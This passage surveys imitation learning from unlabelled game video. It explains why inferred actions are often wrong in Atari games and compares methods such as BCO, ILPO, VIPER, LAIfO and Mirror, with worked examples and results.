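
Unlike Torabi and colleagues, the group used pictures as input, giving the maze agents an image of the whole maze. These pictures are still far simpler than a game screen because only the agent moves, and it has just four actions. Both papers leave Atari games for future work.

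### Retests with other demonstrators and tasks

The demonstrator in the 2020 MountainCar test was weak, averaging −147.3 when the usual standard for solving the task is −110. *Self-Supervised Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2023) used a much better demonstrator, which averaged −98.0. IUPE averaged −167.0, about a third of the way from random play to the demonstrator. In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, IUPE averaged −81.3 and the demonstrator averaged 256.8.

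The 2023 paper also criticises IUPE for needing a hand-written test of success. The paper's method, SAIL, removes the need to define a goal. It trains a discriminator to distinguish the agent's runs from the demonstrator's, and adds a run to the inverse model's training data if the discriminator can't distinguish it from the demonstrator's. SAIL averaged −99.4 in MountainCar and 183.6 in LunarLander.

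BCO also did less well in a later test. In *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment*, Gavenski, Leonetti and Rodrigues (2026) compared several methods on five simulated control tasks, using 10,000 starting positions that had not occurred in training. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 matches the demonstrator, BCO scored between 0.32 and 0.98, averaging 0.59. It scored 0.41 on Ant, where it had nearly matched GAIL in 2018.

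In 2026, Gavenski and colleagues objected that inverse dynamics models assume no two actions lead from one state to the same next state. This assumption can fail in a maze. In a corner with walls to the north and west, pressing either direction leaves the picture unchanged, so it is impossible to tell from the two states which one the agent pressed. Their new method, UfO, doesn't use action labels. It learns a forward model from the agent's play and adjusts the policy until the forward model, given the policy's action, predicts the demonstrator's next state. UfO averaged 1.02, slightly better than the demonstrator. But CILO, a newer method that still labels demonstrations with an inverse dynamics model, averaged 1.01, so inferred labels were not the reason BCO did worse on these tasks.

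## Why are inferred actions often wrong in Atari games, and what has been tried instead?

An inverse dynamics model can identify which button caused a change on the screen only if different buttons cause different changes. In the corner of a maze, walls block two of the four moves, so the model cannot tell those two apart. Atari games ignore button presses much more often.

Bayes' rule shows what the model returns when the screen doesn't settle the question:

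P(a | s, s′) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) · b(a | s)

Here b(a | s) is the probability that the player who produced the training data chose action a in situation s. P(s′ | s, a) depends only on the game, while b depends on that player's habits. If only one action can turn s into s′, the habits don't matter and the model can identify the action. If several actions do so equally reliably, the model divides the probability among them according to how often that player used each one in s. It should use the demonstrator's habits instead, but the video doesn't record them.

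### A jump in mid-air

In Montezuma's Revenge, the explorer can't change course during a jump, so all 18 actions lead to the same next frame. P(s′ | s, a) is then equal for every action, so P(a | s, s′) = b(a | s), the probability of each action in state s in the training data. If that data comes from uniformly random play, the model gives each action a probability of 1/18, or 5.6%. If it comes from a learner that pressed LEFT on 70% of its mid-air steps, the model gives LEFT a probability of 70%, even if the demonstrator held RIGHT throughout the jump.

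Retraining can strengthen such a habit. Guo, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning with Expert State Sequences*, write the model for a small game as a ratio of counts, c(s, a, s′)/Σₐ c(s, a, s′), where c(s, a, s′) is the number of times the agent took action a in s and arrived in s′. Suppose 1,800 mid-air steps of random play include 115 presses of LEFT and fewer of any other action. LEFT's share is only 6.4%, but BCO keeps just the most likely action, so it labels every mid-air step of the demonstration LEFT. The policy learns to press LEFT in mid-air, so after 1,800 more mid-air steps LEFT's share is 1,915 out of 3,600, or 53%, and after another 1,800 it is 69%. More footage wouldn't correct the label, because nothing in the demonstration contradicts it.

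IUPE draws each label at random from the model's probabilities, which prevents an action's share from jumping from 6% to 100% in one round. Ryu and colleagues encountered the problem in Minecraft, where clicking the mouse at empty space has no visible effect. Their inverse model trains on actions it chose itself, and it tended to settle on a single choice for such clicks. They added random noise to the agent's actions so that no action disappeared from the data.

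They also compared an inverse model that BCO had trained while learning a simulated robot task with one trained only on random play. Each was used to infer actions from an expert's frames for goals that were new to it. BCO's model succeeded in 8.5% of attempts at moving one cube, 2.0% with two cubes and 1.5% in a scene with a drawer and a window. The model trained on random play succeeded in 25.3%, 20.7% and 50.0%, respectively. Both failed completely in a maze. On tasks other than the original, BCO's extra experience made its model worse or at least did not help, as would be expected if the agent's choice of actions had become less varied during training. A narrower range of places visited could also explain the result.

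### When a wrong label does no harm

A wrong label in mid-air doesn't matter by itself, since the explorer lands in the same place whichever button the policy presses. Dwango Media Village's *Reproduction Experiment of Video PreTraining (VPT) for Learning to Play Games* (2023) shows how much the accuracy of labels can differ from their usefulness. The research group, part of a Japanese media company, trained an inverse dynamics model for each of three Atari games on 1.26 to 1.48 million frames of human play with recorded actions. It then used the models to label a separate collection of human play and trained one policy on the inferred actions and another on the true ones.

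| | Actions | Accuracy of inferred actions | Policy trained on inferred actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | 9 | About 45% | Scored close to the policy trained on true actions |
| Space Invaders | 6 | About 62% | Close, but neither policy improved much |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 18 | About 80% | Hardly scored |

The game with the most accurate labels had the worst result. In Ms. Pacman, a player who presses towards a wall keeps moving in the current direction, so many different presses have the same effect. Mistaking one of these presses for another lowers the measured accuracy, although it makes no difference to the game.

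In Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, a single badly timed jump can end the attempt. If each of the roughly 100 steps to the key had a one-in-five chance of being wrong, and every wrong step were fatal, the agent would reach the key with probability 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion. If only one wrong step in 20 were fatal, the probability would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The real figure depends on where the errors fall. A network trained on many similar frames can still learn the right action when errors are scattered, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones, but it will learn a mistake that recurs at every jump.

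Cloning also compounds such errors, because the agent has no labels at all, right or wrong, for the screens it reaches by mistake.

Two actions are fully interchangeable only if they leave the whole game in the same condition, including anything the screen doesn't show. The fire button often fails this test. Here is an invented shooting game in which the player has to release FIRE before the next press can produce a shot:

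| Step | Demonstrator | Next frame in the video | Inferred action | What happens when the policy copies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Presses FIRE | A shot appears | FIRE | A shot appears |
| 2 | Releases FIRE | The shot moves | FIRE | The shot moves |
| 3 | Presses FIRE | A second shot appears | FIRE | No second shot |

At step 2, holding the FIRE button and releasing it lead to the same next frame, so a learner that usually holds FIRE will label the step FIRE. The mistake becomes visible only one step later.

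Such a difference can also help the agent. Ryu and colleagues found that their expert in Zaxxon and Assault pressed FIRE many times without producing a shot. Their agent followed the expert's video frames without copying those presses, and it outscored the expert in both games. In Zaxxon it released the button more often, so later presses fired shots, and in Assault it overheated its gun less.

A longer stretch of video can resolve some of these cases, because the second shot at step 3 is evidence that the player released the button at step 2. Dwango Media Village's model received 40 frames and estimated an action for each. The group kept only the labels for the middle 20, which had enough frames on both sides. According to the same account, the original VPT model for Minecraft took in 128 frames and kept the labels for the middle 64. BCO's original form infers each action from a single pair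 of states, so it lacks the evidence from surrounding frames.

### What random play never shows

If the agent has never gone from s to s′, the ratio of counts is 0/0. A neural network still returns a probability for each action, but it has to extrapolate from other transitions. Salimans and Chen estimate that random play in Montezuma's Revenge earns one reward per half a million steps. At that rate, an agent that starts with 20,000 random steps would pick up the key 0.04 times on average, so its inverse model would almost certainly train without an example of picking it up.

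Random play uses every button equally but stays near the start of the game, while the learner's own play gets further but is biased toward the actions the learner already favors. One compromise is to mix the two, as ABCO does.

Another remedy is to add fully labelled data from other Atari games. *Multi-Environment Pretraining Enables Transfer to Action Limited Datasets* describes an inverse dynamics model trained on such data together with a small amount from the target game. Adding even one other game substantially improved the labels, and data equal to 12 minutes of play in the target game was enough to significantly improve the resulting agent. This suggests that some of what a model learns about joysticks and moving figures carries over between games. The method still needs some recorded actions, which YouTube videos don't include.

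### What two frames leave out

Even two frames may not show how fast an object was already moving. For example, a spaceship might keep its speed unless the player pushes right, which adds 1, or left, which subtracts 1. If it moves from position 50 to 52, it may have had a speed of 1 and a push to the right, a speed of 2 and no push, or a speed of 3 and a push to the left. If the frame before showed the ship at position 49, its speed was 1 and the player pushed right.

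MountainCar avoids this ambiguity by including velocity in the state. In *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation*, Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2019) tested BCO and their own method on CoinRun, a platform game with pictures as input. They drew a block into each training picture to show the player's horizontal and vertical speed. Real footage has no such block, so an Atari agent has to work out speed from a stack of frames.

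Timing can leave a step without a correct label. A person can change buttons on any of the emulator's 60 frames a second, but an agent with an action repeat of four holds each action for four frames. If the explorer walks one pixel per frame and the player holds RIGHT for two frames out of four, the explorer moves two pixels. The agent can only move the explorer four pixels or none, so neither label reproduces the step. A few such errors before a jump can put the explorer on the wrong side of an edge.

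*Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) addresses a more general form of this mismatch, in which the agent can't make some of the expert's moves. Its method searches the agent's past play for a sequence of actions that reaches a later state on the expert's path, then teaches the agent the first action of that sequence. In one maze where the agent and the expert shared only some moves, the method found the best route after 43,000 steps, compared with 121,000 for DQN. The method was tested only in mazes, but the same search could in principle find two agent steps that together match an awkward stretch of human play.

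Sticky actions make some inferred labels wrong, because the emulator may carry out the previous action instead of the one the agent records, but the damage is limited. Suppose the emulator repeats the previous action for a whole step with probability 0.25, the agent chooses uniformly at random among 18 actions, and every action has its own visible effect. When the screen shows the effect of LEFT, LEFT is still by far the most likely label, because the agent chose it with probability 0.75 + 0.25/18, or 76%, and each other action with probability 1.4%.

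### BCO on seven Atari games

Ryu and colleagues ran BCO on Assault, Atlantis, Boxing, Freeway, Kangaroo, Pong and Zaxxon as a baseline for Mirror, their agent that follows a video model's plans. For each game, BCO received 50 episodes played by a trained DQN agent, without the actions. It could then choose one million actions in the game, each repeated four times, for a total of about four million emulator frames. Its input was a stack of four small grey frames, and the games used sticky actions with the standard probability of 0.25.

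The implementation differed somewhat from Torabi and colleagues'. The inverse model inferred short sequences of actions, and the policy carried out two of them, or four in Atlantis and Kangaroo, before receiving a new screen image. Ryu and colleagues chose the retraining schedule by testing nine combinations on Pong. The agent started with 20,000 steps and then retrained about every 8,000 steps, allowing roughly 120 rounds.

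BCO did substantially worse than Mirror across the seven games. Ryu and colleagues plot BCO's scores as a percentage of the expert's but don't list the exact numbers. A third method, which trained an agent to reach pictures generated by a video model, did better than BCO but far worse than Mirror.

BCO did poorly even though the set-up avoided several of the difficulties of YouTube footage. The demonstrations came from the agent's own emulator, so there was no domain gap, and the expert used the same action repeat as the agent. Logos and frame rates therefore can't explain the result. The agent also had only the buttons that are useful in each game, so there were fewer redundant actions to confuse.

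It's less clear that the inferred actions alone caused the difference. Ryu and colleagues attribute it to how the agents gathered data, since a video plan keeps steering Mirror towards useful transitions. But Mirror's video model also trained on far more expert footage. Its training set grew to between 3.5 and 13 million transitions per task across their game and robot tests, and included examples of an expert recovering from the agent's mistakes. BCO had 50 episodes of good play and no recoveries. Training BCO on the larger collection would show how much of the difference is due to the data. Ryu and colleagues didn't include Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! or Private Eye, so their result is little evidence about those games, beyond making success there look unlikely.

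Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis tested BCO on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, again with sticky actions. They used deliberately mediocre experts in Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They say two other methods of imitation from observation came close to the expert, but don't say the same of BCO.

### Using the score to correct the labels

If an agent can see the game score, it has a way of finding out that a label is bad. Guo and colleagues add inferred actions to ordinary reinforcement learning. Their policy π maximises the sum of two main terms:

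A(s) log π(a | s) + log π(â | ŝ)

In the first term, a is an action the agent took itself, and A(s) measures how much better the outcome was than the agent had expected. In the second, ŝ is a screen from the demonstration and â is the action inferred for it. If an inferred label makes the agent hold FIRE, the second term raises the probability of holding it. But attempts in which the agent happens to release the button earn more points, so the first term raises the probability of releasing it. A third, smaller term keeps the policy from becoming too predictable.

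The inverse model trains at the same time on the agent's own play. Guo and colleagues have it infer the action from the difference between the embeddings of two successive screens, since much of what a screen shows has nothing to do with the last action. They also require the inferred action to reproduce the change it was inferred from. In tests on a small taxi-driving task and eight Atari games, they reported faster learning than reinforcement learning alone and better policies than BCO's. BCO did not use the score, so the comparison with it is uneven.

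Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's DIIQN combines inferred actions with DQN more cautiously. Unlike BCO, it accounts for the uncertainty of each inferred action by estimating its error and giving it little weight until the agent has explored similar transitions. It also compares the estimated value of the expert's action with that of the agent's own choice, and relies on the expert less as the agent improves. In Space Invaders, the expert's influence rose for the first 1.5 million steps, held steady for another million and was almost gone by five million.

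DIIQN scored between 24% and 130% more than plain DQN in four MinAtar games and about the same in Freeway, where DQN finds a near-optimal policy without help. In Space Invaders, where the expert scored 95, DIIQN scored 126 when it accepted expert screens that were only loosely similar to the agent's own, and 186 when it required a much closer match.

Dwango Media Village's labels were also more useful than the cloned policies suggested. The group trained each policy learned from inferred actions for another 15 million steps, using reinforcement learning on the game score, and compared it with the same algorithm starting from an untrained policy. The results are averaged over five training runs.

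| | Reinforcement learning only | Starting from the cloned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | 1,631 | 2,044 |
| Space Invaders | 643 | 899 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 1,998 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, a policy that hardly ever scored still brought the agent close enough to the rewards for reinforcement learning to take over. The 1,998 points are fewer than the 2,497 that PPO averaged without demonstrations or an exploration bonus, though PPO trained for much longer. Random network distillation and Go-Explore, which are designed to explore, have scored far more. All of these methods depend on the environment reward, so they no longer address imitation from observation alone, and the reward can't correct an agent that never scores.

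### Learning codes before buttons

Edwards and colleagues' method, ILPO, reverses the order of BCO's steps. It first learns from the video what kinds of change occur and which one the expert would choose. These kinds of change are called latent actions, and each is a numbered code that isn't yet matched to a button. The agent then learns which buttons cause them.

A network G takes the current state and a code z and predicts the change Δ that follows. It makes one prediction for each code, and training adjusts only the closest:

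L = min over z of ‖Δ − G(s, z)‖²

If a figure on a line moves one step right 80% of the time and one step left 20% of the time, a network that makes a single prediction settles on the average, +0.6, which never happens. With two codes, the network makes a prediction for each. One moves towards +1 and the other towards −1, because each observed change corrects only the prediction closest to it. A second network, the latent policy π(z | s), learns how likely each code is by making the weighted average of the predictions match what the expert did. Here the average has to be +0.6, so the policy gives the code for "right" a probability of 0.8.

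The agent then plays the game, and after each step it checks which code's prediction was closest to what happened. It trains a third network to predict the probability of each real action, given that code and the situation. Edwards and colleagues compare this to watching a friend play a video game and then picking up the joystick. Matching a few codes to real actions takes less practice than learning a whole inverse dynamics model.

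On CartPole and Acrobot, ILPO matched the expert after fewer than 100 steps of practice. It beat BCO on MountainCar, though neither reached the expert's level. In CoinRun, the agents learned from 1,000 expert episodes, using images of 128 by 128 pixels. ILPO did significantly better than BCO with the same amount of practice on both an easy and a hard level, but worse than the expert. Some runs solved the level almost at once, while others never learned because of an unlucky start. Using five codes worked better than using seven, the number of real actions, probably because the expert seldom used some of those actions.

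This approach helps with the mid-air jump, where all 18 buttons cause the same change. One code is enough for all of them, so the latent policy doesn't have to guess which button the demonstrator pressed. The habit b(a | s) matters again when the agent links buttons to codes, because it determines which of the 18 is linked to that code. This is harmless in mid-air, but releasing FIRE doesn't get its own code either, because it has no visible effect until later.

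ILPO also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which sticky actions violate. It works less well if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, because the video then shows only one change to learn from. Edwards and colleagues did not test it on Atari games.

### Latent actions on Atari

*Become a Proficient Player with Limited Data through Watching Pure Videos* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces FICC, a method that extracts a code for the hidden action between two frames. An inverse network produces the code, a forward network uses it to predict the next frame, and training makes the two networks consistent. FICC uses vector quantization, which replaces the inverse network's output with the nearest entry in a fixed-size list of codes. This limits how much detail about the next frame a code can carry.

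FICC keeps the networks that process the screen and predict the game's behaviour, and uses them in EfficientZero, a reinforcement learning method that plans by looking ahead in a learned model. The agent then plays for 50,000 steps, about an hour of game time at four frames a step, and learns from the score instead of using the codes to copy players.

After that hour, FICC averaged 118.4% of the human level across the games, with a median of 36.0%. These figures are 85.6% and 65.1% higher than those of EfficientZero without the videos, which implies that EfficientZero reached about 64% and 22%. A few games with very high scores pull FICC's average up, while in at least half of the games it was still far below the human level. The videos improved both the average and the median, so the gain isn't due to those few games alone.

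*Videos are Sample-Efficient Supervisions* (2025) describes these videos as "action-free agent experience", meaning they were recordings of other programs playing, with the actions left out, rather than videos from the internet. FICC's result is good evidence that latent actions can capture how an Atari game responds to its player, but it doesn't show that they would still do so in videos with a webcam picture in the corner.

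### When the codes describe the wrong changes

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives reasons to doubt that they would. Most of it studies latent action models with two networks. An inverse network reads two successive frames o and o′ and produces a code z, and a forward network reconstructs o′ from o and z. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖o′ − ô′‖², where ô′ is the reconstruction. *Segment to Focus* (2026) points out that the forward network has access to o′ only through z. The error therefore falls when z includes anything in o′ that the forward network can't predict from o, whether or not the player caused it.

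*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) analyses a latent action model in which both networks are linear, and shows that the code captures the changes with the largest variance, whether or not the action caused them. In simulations with weak background noise, the code captured the action first. Once the noise was stronger than the action's effect, the code captured the noise first, and no code size kept the noise out.

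In a game video, the explorer might cover 200 pixels and the streamer's webcam picture 8,000. If both change by a similar amount per pixel, the webcam contributes 40 times as much to the error. A code with little capacity would then encode the streamer's head movements instead of the explorer's. The skull in Montezuma's Revenge is less of a problem because it rolls at a steady speed, so the forward network can predict it from a stack of earlier frames without the code.

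Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger statement for linear models in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*. If the irrelevant part of the scene varies in every direction of the representation, every solution with the lowest reconstruction error has a code that depends on that part. They then looked for the same leak in LAPA, a nonlinear model for robot videos, using pairs of recordings with the same movements but different robot bodies. They gave the inverse network a current frame with the original robot and a next frame with the altered one. If the code had described only the movement, the forward network could have drawn the original robot in its new position.

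The model drew something like the altered robot instead of the original. Measured by signal-to-noise ratio, the match with the original robot's true next frame was 7.3 decibels worse than in normal use, but the match with the altered robot's frame was only 1.9 decibels worse than when the model processed the altered video throughout. The code had carried the robot's appearance from one frame to the next.

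Lee and colleagues also split the strength of the interference into two factors: how often the irrelevant part changes and how strongly the representation responds when it does. A webcam picture changes all the time, so only the second factor can be reduced. One way to reduce it is to replace the model's raw pixel input with the output of a visual network that responds little to such changes. Aytar and colleagues' embedding might do this for Atari footage, since its units seemed not to respond to features specific to one recording. *Segment to Focus* uses segmentation, which marks out the objects in a picture, to direct the model towards the part that matters, and it needs no recorded actions.

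*Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) argues, as its title indicates, that some recorded actions are necessary. They help because a webcam picture doesn't help predict which button was pressed, so training on real buttons makes the code less likely to include the picture. An Atari agent can record any number of its own actions, but its emulator frames contain no webcams or chat windows for the model to learn to ignore. Researchers could paste such overlays onto the frames, much as Magne and colleagues generated artificial controller displays to train their button reader.

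## Can a model trained to predict expert video supply a reward or a plan?

Latent action models generate the next frame only to infer the player's action, but the predictions of a model trained on expert play can guide an agent directly. If the model gives a high probability to the frame that follows the agent's action, the agent is probably playing like the expert, so that probability can serve as an imitation reward. The model can also generate the frames an expert would produce next, which the agent can use as a plan.

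### Rewarding likely frames

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced VIPER, which uses the probability as a reward. They train a video model on expert footage, freeze it, and reward the agent at each step with

r = ln p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Here x₁ to xₜ are the frames so far and xₜ₊₁ is the frame after the agent's action. Over an episode, these logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole video. The Atari model uses a window of only 16 frames to keep the calculation manageable.

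The model uses one network to encode each frame, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, as a 16 by 16 grid of codes from a list of 1,024. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, then predicts these codes, rather than pixels, one at a time. The reward is the sum of the 256 log-probabilities. If every code in a frame has a probability of 0.99, the reward is −2.6. If the eight codes around a misplaced ball each have a probability of 0.01 instead, the reward falls to −39.3.

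A VIPER agent can earn a good reward anywhere in the game, as long as the last few frames look like expert play. The YouTube agent of Aytar and colleagues, by contrast, has to follow a particular video and can miss its checkpoints. But VIPER's model needs much more footage than one ten-minute recording.

To get that footage, Escontrela and colleagues trained an expert for each of seven Atari games by reinforcement learning on the game score, let it play 1,000 episodes and kept the best 100. They then trained one video model on all seven games, with a label for the current game as an extra input. The agents were trained without the game score, using DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns a model of the game and trains the agent inside it.

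VIPER approached the performance of an agent trained on the game score, and it outperformed Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), an imitation method that uses a discriminator. The abstract makes a slightly stronger claim of expert-level control. The paper reports the Atari scores only as curves, averaged over three training runs and scaled so that a typical human scores 1. An average on this scale can depend heavily on one or two games with very high scores.

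In Pong, the score display interfered with VIPER's reward. The expert never conceded a point, so the opponent's score was zero in every training video. Once the agent conceded a point, the screen showed a digit that had never appeared there in the training videos, the rewards became noisier, and the agent began to play erratically. Hiding the scoreboard while training the video model made play more stable. If one unfamiliar digit has this effect, the different colours and overlays in a YouTube recording would probably cause serious trouble. VIPER did not have to handle these differences because its training footage came from the same emulator as the agent's screen.

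### Why standing still can pay

A high probability doesn't always mean good play. Escontrela and colleagues explain this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but that would practically never occur, and a typical sequence has about 600 heads. They also note that the most probable image under a model of handwritten digits is often an empty background.

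Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and an agent that could choose how each flip lands received the log-probability of that outcome as its reward. Always choosing heads would earn ln 0.6, or −0.51 per flip. Choosing heads 60% of the time would earn 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, or −0.67 per flip on average. The reward therefore favours the agent that imitates the coin less accurately.

The remedy is to reward variety as well. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the distribution q of the agent's videos differs from the model's distribution p:

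KL(q ‖ p) = −E_q[ln p(x)] − H(q)

E_q is the average over the agent's videos, and the entropy H(q) measures how varied they are. Always choosing heads has zero entropy, so its total stays at −0.51. Matching the coin has an entropy of 0.67, which raises its total to 0, the highest possible value.

VIPER can't calculate the entropy of the agent's videos exactly, so it adds an exploration bonus instead:

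r = ln p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) + βr_expl

In the Atari experiments, the bonus comes from Plan2Explore, which trains several models to predict what happens next and rewards the agent more where their predictions disagree. Disagreement is only a substitute for entropy, so the guarantee from the coin example doesn't carry over exactly. Even so, the bonus mattered on simulated control tasks, where the agents' behaviour collapsed without it (β = 0) and improved as its weight increased.

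In a game, doing nothing is often the equivalent of always choosing heads. Suppose a player who has stood still for a second usually stays still a little longer, so the model gives another motionless frame a probability of 0.95. An agent that waits then receives a reward of −0.05 per step. An agent that keeps playing reaches moments when the expert might have gone either way or fired at any of several times, so it averages perhaps −0.3 per step. With the discount factor of 0.995 used in these experiments, the total discounted reward is −10 for waiting forever and −60 for playing forever.

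The researchers saw this problem in several forms. On robot tasks filmed at a high frame rate, neighbouring frames were almost identical, so the model gave stationary videos a high probability and the trained robots rarely moved. Using only every fourth frame helped. When the researchers replaced the transformer with a network that made a single prediction instead of assigning probabilities to many, agents often settled into a fixed pose. They also point out that a model without earlier frames would encourage standing still on many tasks, because it would score each frame by itself.

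A related limitation they list is that in games with random events, the agent may prefer situations the model can predict with certainty, even when the expert would risk leaving them. The formula also has a weakness in games that can end early, because a log-probability is never positive. An agent could in principle increase its total reward by losing all its lives quickly, unless the exploration bonus made it worthwhile to keep playing.

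In *Diffusion Reward*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found another problem with VIPER's reward. On simulated robot tasks, it dropped noticeably for expert videos that weren't in the training set, although the behaviour in them was just as good. Their method generates several possible next frames from the agent's recent frames and gives a higher reward when the generated frames are alike. The generated frames differed by 0.017 on a measure of visual distance after expert behaviour and by 0.060 after random behaviour.

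This reward held up better on new expert videos. However, it increases directly with predictability, so agents still have an incentive to wait. Huang and colleagues also added an exploration bonus and a signal for completing the task, so their agents learned from more than video. They did not test any Atari games.

### Rewarding what a discriminator takes for the expert's play

An adversarial reward discourages waiting in a different way, because it depends on how often the agent does something. Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning from Visual Observations using Latent Information*, developed one such method, LAIfO. It turns a stack of recent frames into an embedding z and trains a discriminator D on pairs of successive embeddings. Training maximises

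E_expert[log D(z, z′)] + E_agent[log(1 − D(z, z′))]

together with a term that keeps D from changing too abruptly between similar inputs. The agent's reward is D(z, z′) itself, a number between 0 and 1.

Burnwal and colleagues give the optimal discriminator for this kind of objective. Its value for a transition is e/(e + g), where e is the transition's share of the expert's play and g is its share of the agent's. Suppose standing still accounts for 1% of the expert's transitions but 90% of the agent's. The reward for standing still is then 0.01/0.91, or about 0.01. If walking towards the key accounts for 3% of the expert's transitions and 1% of the agent's, the reward for it is 0.75. As the agent stands still less and walks towards the key more, both rewards move towards 0.5. VIPER's model is frozen, so it gives the same reward for the thousandth motionless frame as for the first.

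Giammarino and colleagues also prove that matching transitions is enough under certain conditions. If J is the expected total of discounted environment rewards, then

|J(expert) − J(agent)| ≤ 2R_max/(1 − γ) · D_TV

R_max is the size of the largest possible reward, and D_TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of transitions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If R_max is 1 and γ is 0.99, a distance of 0.05 means the agent can fall short of the expert by at most 10, where the largest possible shortfall is 200.

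This bound holds when the reward depends only on what changed. If the reward also depends on which button caused the change, the bound needs another term for how differently the expert and the agent choose actions for the same transition, and that term can't be calculated from video without recorded actions. An Atari score normally depends on what happens in the game, so LAIfO doesn't need to know which buttons the demonstrator pressed.

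The proof also requires that the embedding contain everything relevant about the state of the game and that the expert and the agent share an environment. YouTube footage does not meet the second condition, which may be why Aytar and colleagues made no progress with an adversarial method.

On 13 simulated control tasks, LAIfO scored close to the expert in most cases but reached only a little over half the expert's score on the two tasks with a four-legged robot. Even with a single expert episode of a two-legged robot running, it averaged 612 points, against 640 for the expert. Behavioural cloning, given the same episode and its true actions, averaged 29.

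Giammarino and colleagues did not test LAIfO on Atari games, but Ryu and colleagues adapted it for Atari by replacing its learning algorithm with a version of DQN. They tried 36 combinations of settings on Pong and gave LAIfO 50 expert episodes per game. Its returns on the seven Atari games were limited, and they don't identify the cause.

One possible cause is the instability that Escontrela and colleagues criticise in adversarial methods. If the discriminator finds any irrelevant feature that separates expert from agent, it can classify everything the agent does as fake, and the reward no longer distinguishes better play from worse. They suspect this happened to AMP, which did far worse on control tasks when it learned from videos of all the tasks together than from videos of one task.

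### Following a predicted frame

A reward measures only how good a step was, so the agent has to try different actions to find out how to do better. A generated frame is more specific because it shows where the player, the enemies and the shots should be next. Ryu and colleagues' agent, Mirror, uses these frames as a plan and trains an inverse dynamics model to carry it out.

In the Atari version, the agent starts with 5,000 random actions. It then repeats five steps:

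1. The video planner generates the next two frames an expert would produce, or the next four in Atlantis and Kangaroo.
2. The inverse dynamics model infers the actions that would lead from the agent's recent frames to the planned ones.
3. The agent carries out those actions in the emulator.
4. The program stores the actions with the frames that actually followed, and keeps the latest 100,000 steps.
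5. The inverse dynamics model trains on samples from this store, with one update for every five actions.

The planner stays fixed, and only the inverse dynamics model learns. The model needs no reward because each training example pairs an action with its actual result. If the agent tries to move up but moves right instead, the failed attempt is still a correct example of how to move right.

Unlike BCO, Mirror never trains on actions inferred from the expert's video. When Mirror infers the wrong action, the agent ends up somewhere other than planned, and the planner makes a new plan from there.

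### How the agent gets past an obstacle

An invented scene from Montezuma's Revenge shows how this produces new skills. The explorer is standing at the foot of a ladder, and the agent has never climbed one. An expert would climb, so the planner generates a frame with the explorer on the first rung. The inverse dynamics model has no example of such a change, so it spreads its probability over many buttons and gives UP only 5%.

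| Attempt | Planned frame | Action drawn | Result | New training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the first rung | FIRE | Jumps and lands in the same place | How to jump |
| 2 | On the first rung | RIGHT | Steps away from the ladder | How to move right |
| 3 | Back at the ladder | LEFT | Returns to the ladder | How to move left |
| 4 | On the first rung | UP | Climbs | How to climb |

Each time the explorer returns to the foot of the ladder, the planner generates the same change, because an expert would still climb. The agent therefore keeps trying where it lacks a skill. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the agent needs 20 attempts on average, and the probability of failing 100 times in a row is about 0.6%.

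After the first success, the store contains a real example of climbing. Training on it raises the probability of UP whenever the planned frame shows the explorer higher on a ladder, so the next climb takes fewer attempts and adds more examples. The agent can learn to climb without using the fact that the ladder leads to a key worth points.

The process depends on choosing actions with some randomness. If the agent always chose the most probable action, it could keep pressing the same wrong button forever. On Atari, Mirror samples actions from the inverse model's distribution during training and chooses them deterministically only during testing. On the robot tasks, Ryu and colleagues also added noise to the actions.

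It also depends on the planner producing a sensible frame after every mistake. In the table, the planner has to show the way back when the explorer steps to the right of the ladder. If the expert never overshoots a ladder, the video doesn't show how to return to it. Obstacles that kill the explorer take longer to learn, because the agent has to get back to them before each new attempt. If getting back took 40 decisions and one attempt in 20 succeeded, the first success would take about 800 decisions.

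### Results on seven Atari games

Ryu and colleagues ran Mirror on the seven games from their BCO test, which are also the games used for VIPER. They kept the same DQN experts, sticky actions and limit of one million decisions, or about 18.5 hours of play. They tested the agents every 25,000 decisions over 20 episodes and reported scores as percentages of the expert's.

Mirror was tested with two planners, a learned video model and an "oracle" that used the expert itself to produce the frames. As described for Minecraft, the oracle starts a second copy of the game from the agent's current situation, has the expert play on from there, and uses the resulting frames as the plan. The agent never receives the expert's actions. Nobody could build such a planner from recorded footage, but testing with it shows how well the rest of the method works when the plan is as good as the expert.

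| Method | What the expert's play provides | Result across the seven games |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror, oracle planner | Frames generated on demand | Matched the expert on average |
| Mirror, learned planner | A trained video planner | Below the expert, above all the methods below |
| Grounding | The same kind of planner, used to set goals | Better than BCO, far below Mirror |
| VIPER | A reward for likely frames | Low returns |
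| LAIfO | A reward from a discriminator | Limited returns |
| BCO | Frames to label with inferred actions | Far below Mirror |

The paper gives numerical percentages for only two games and shows the rest as curves. With the oracle, Mirror reached about 110% of the expert's score in Assault and 125% in Zaxxon, the two games in which it avoided the expert's useless presses of FIRE. If the oracle agent's average across all seven games was exactly 100%, the other five must have averaged about 93%, so it scored below the expert in at least one of them.

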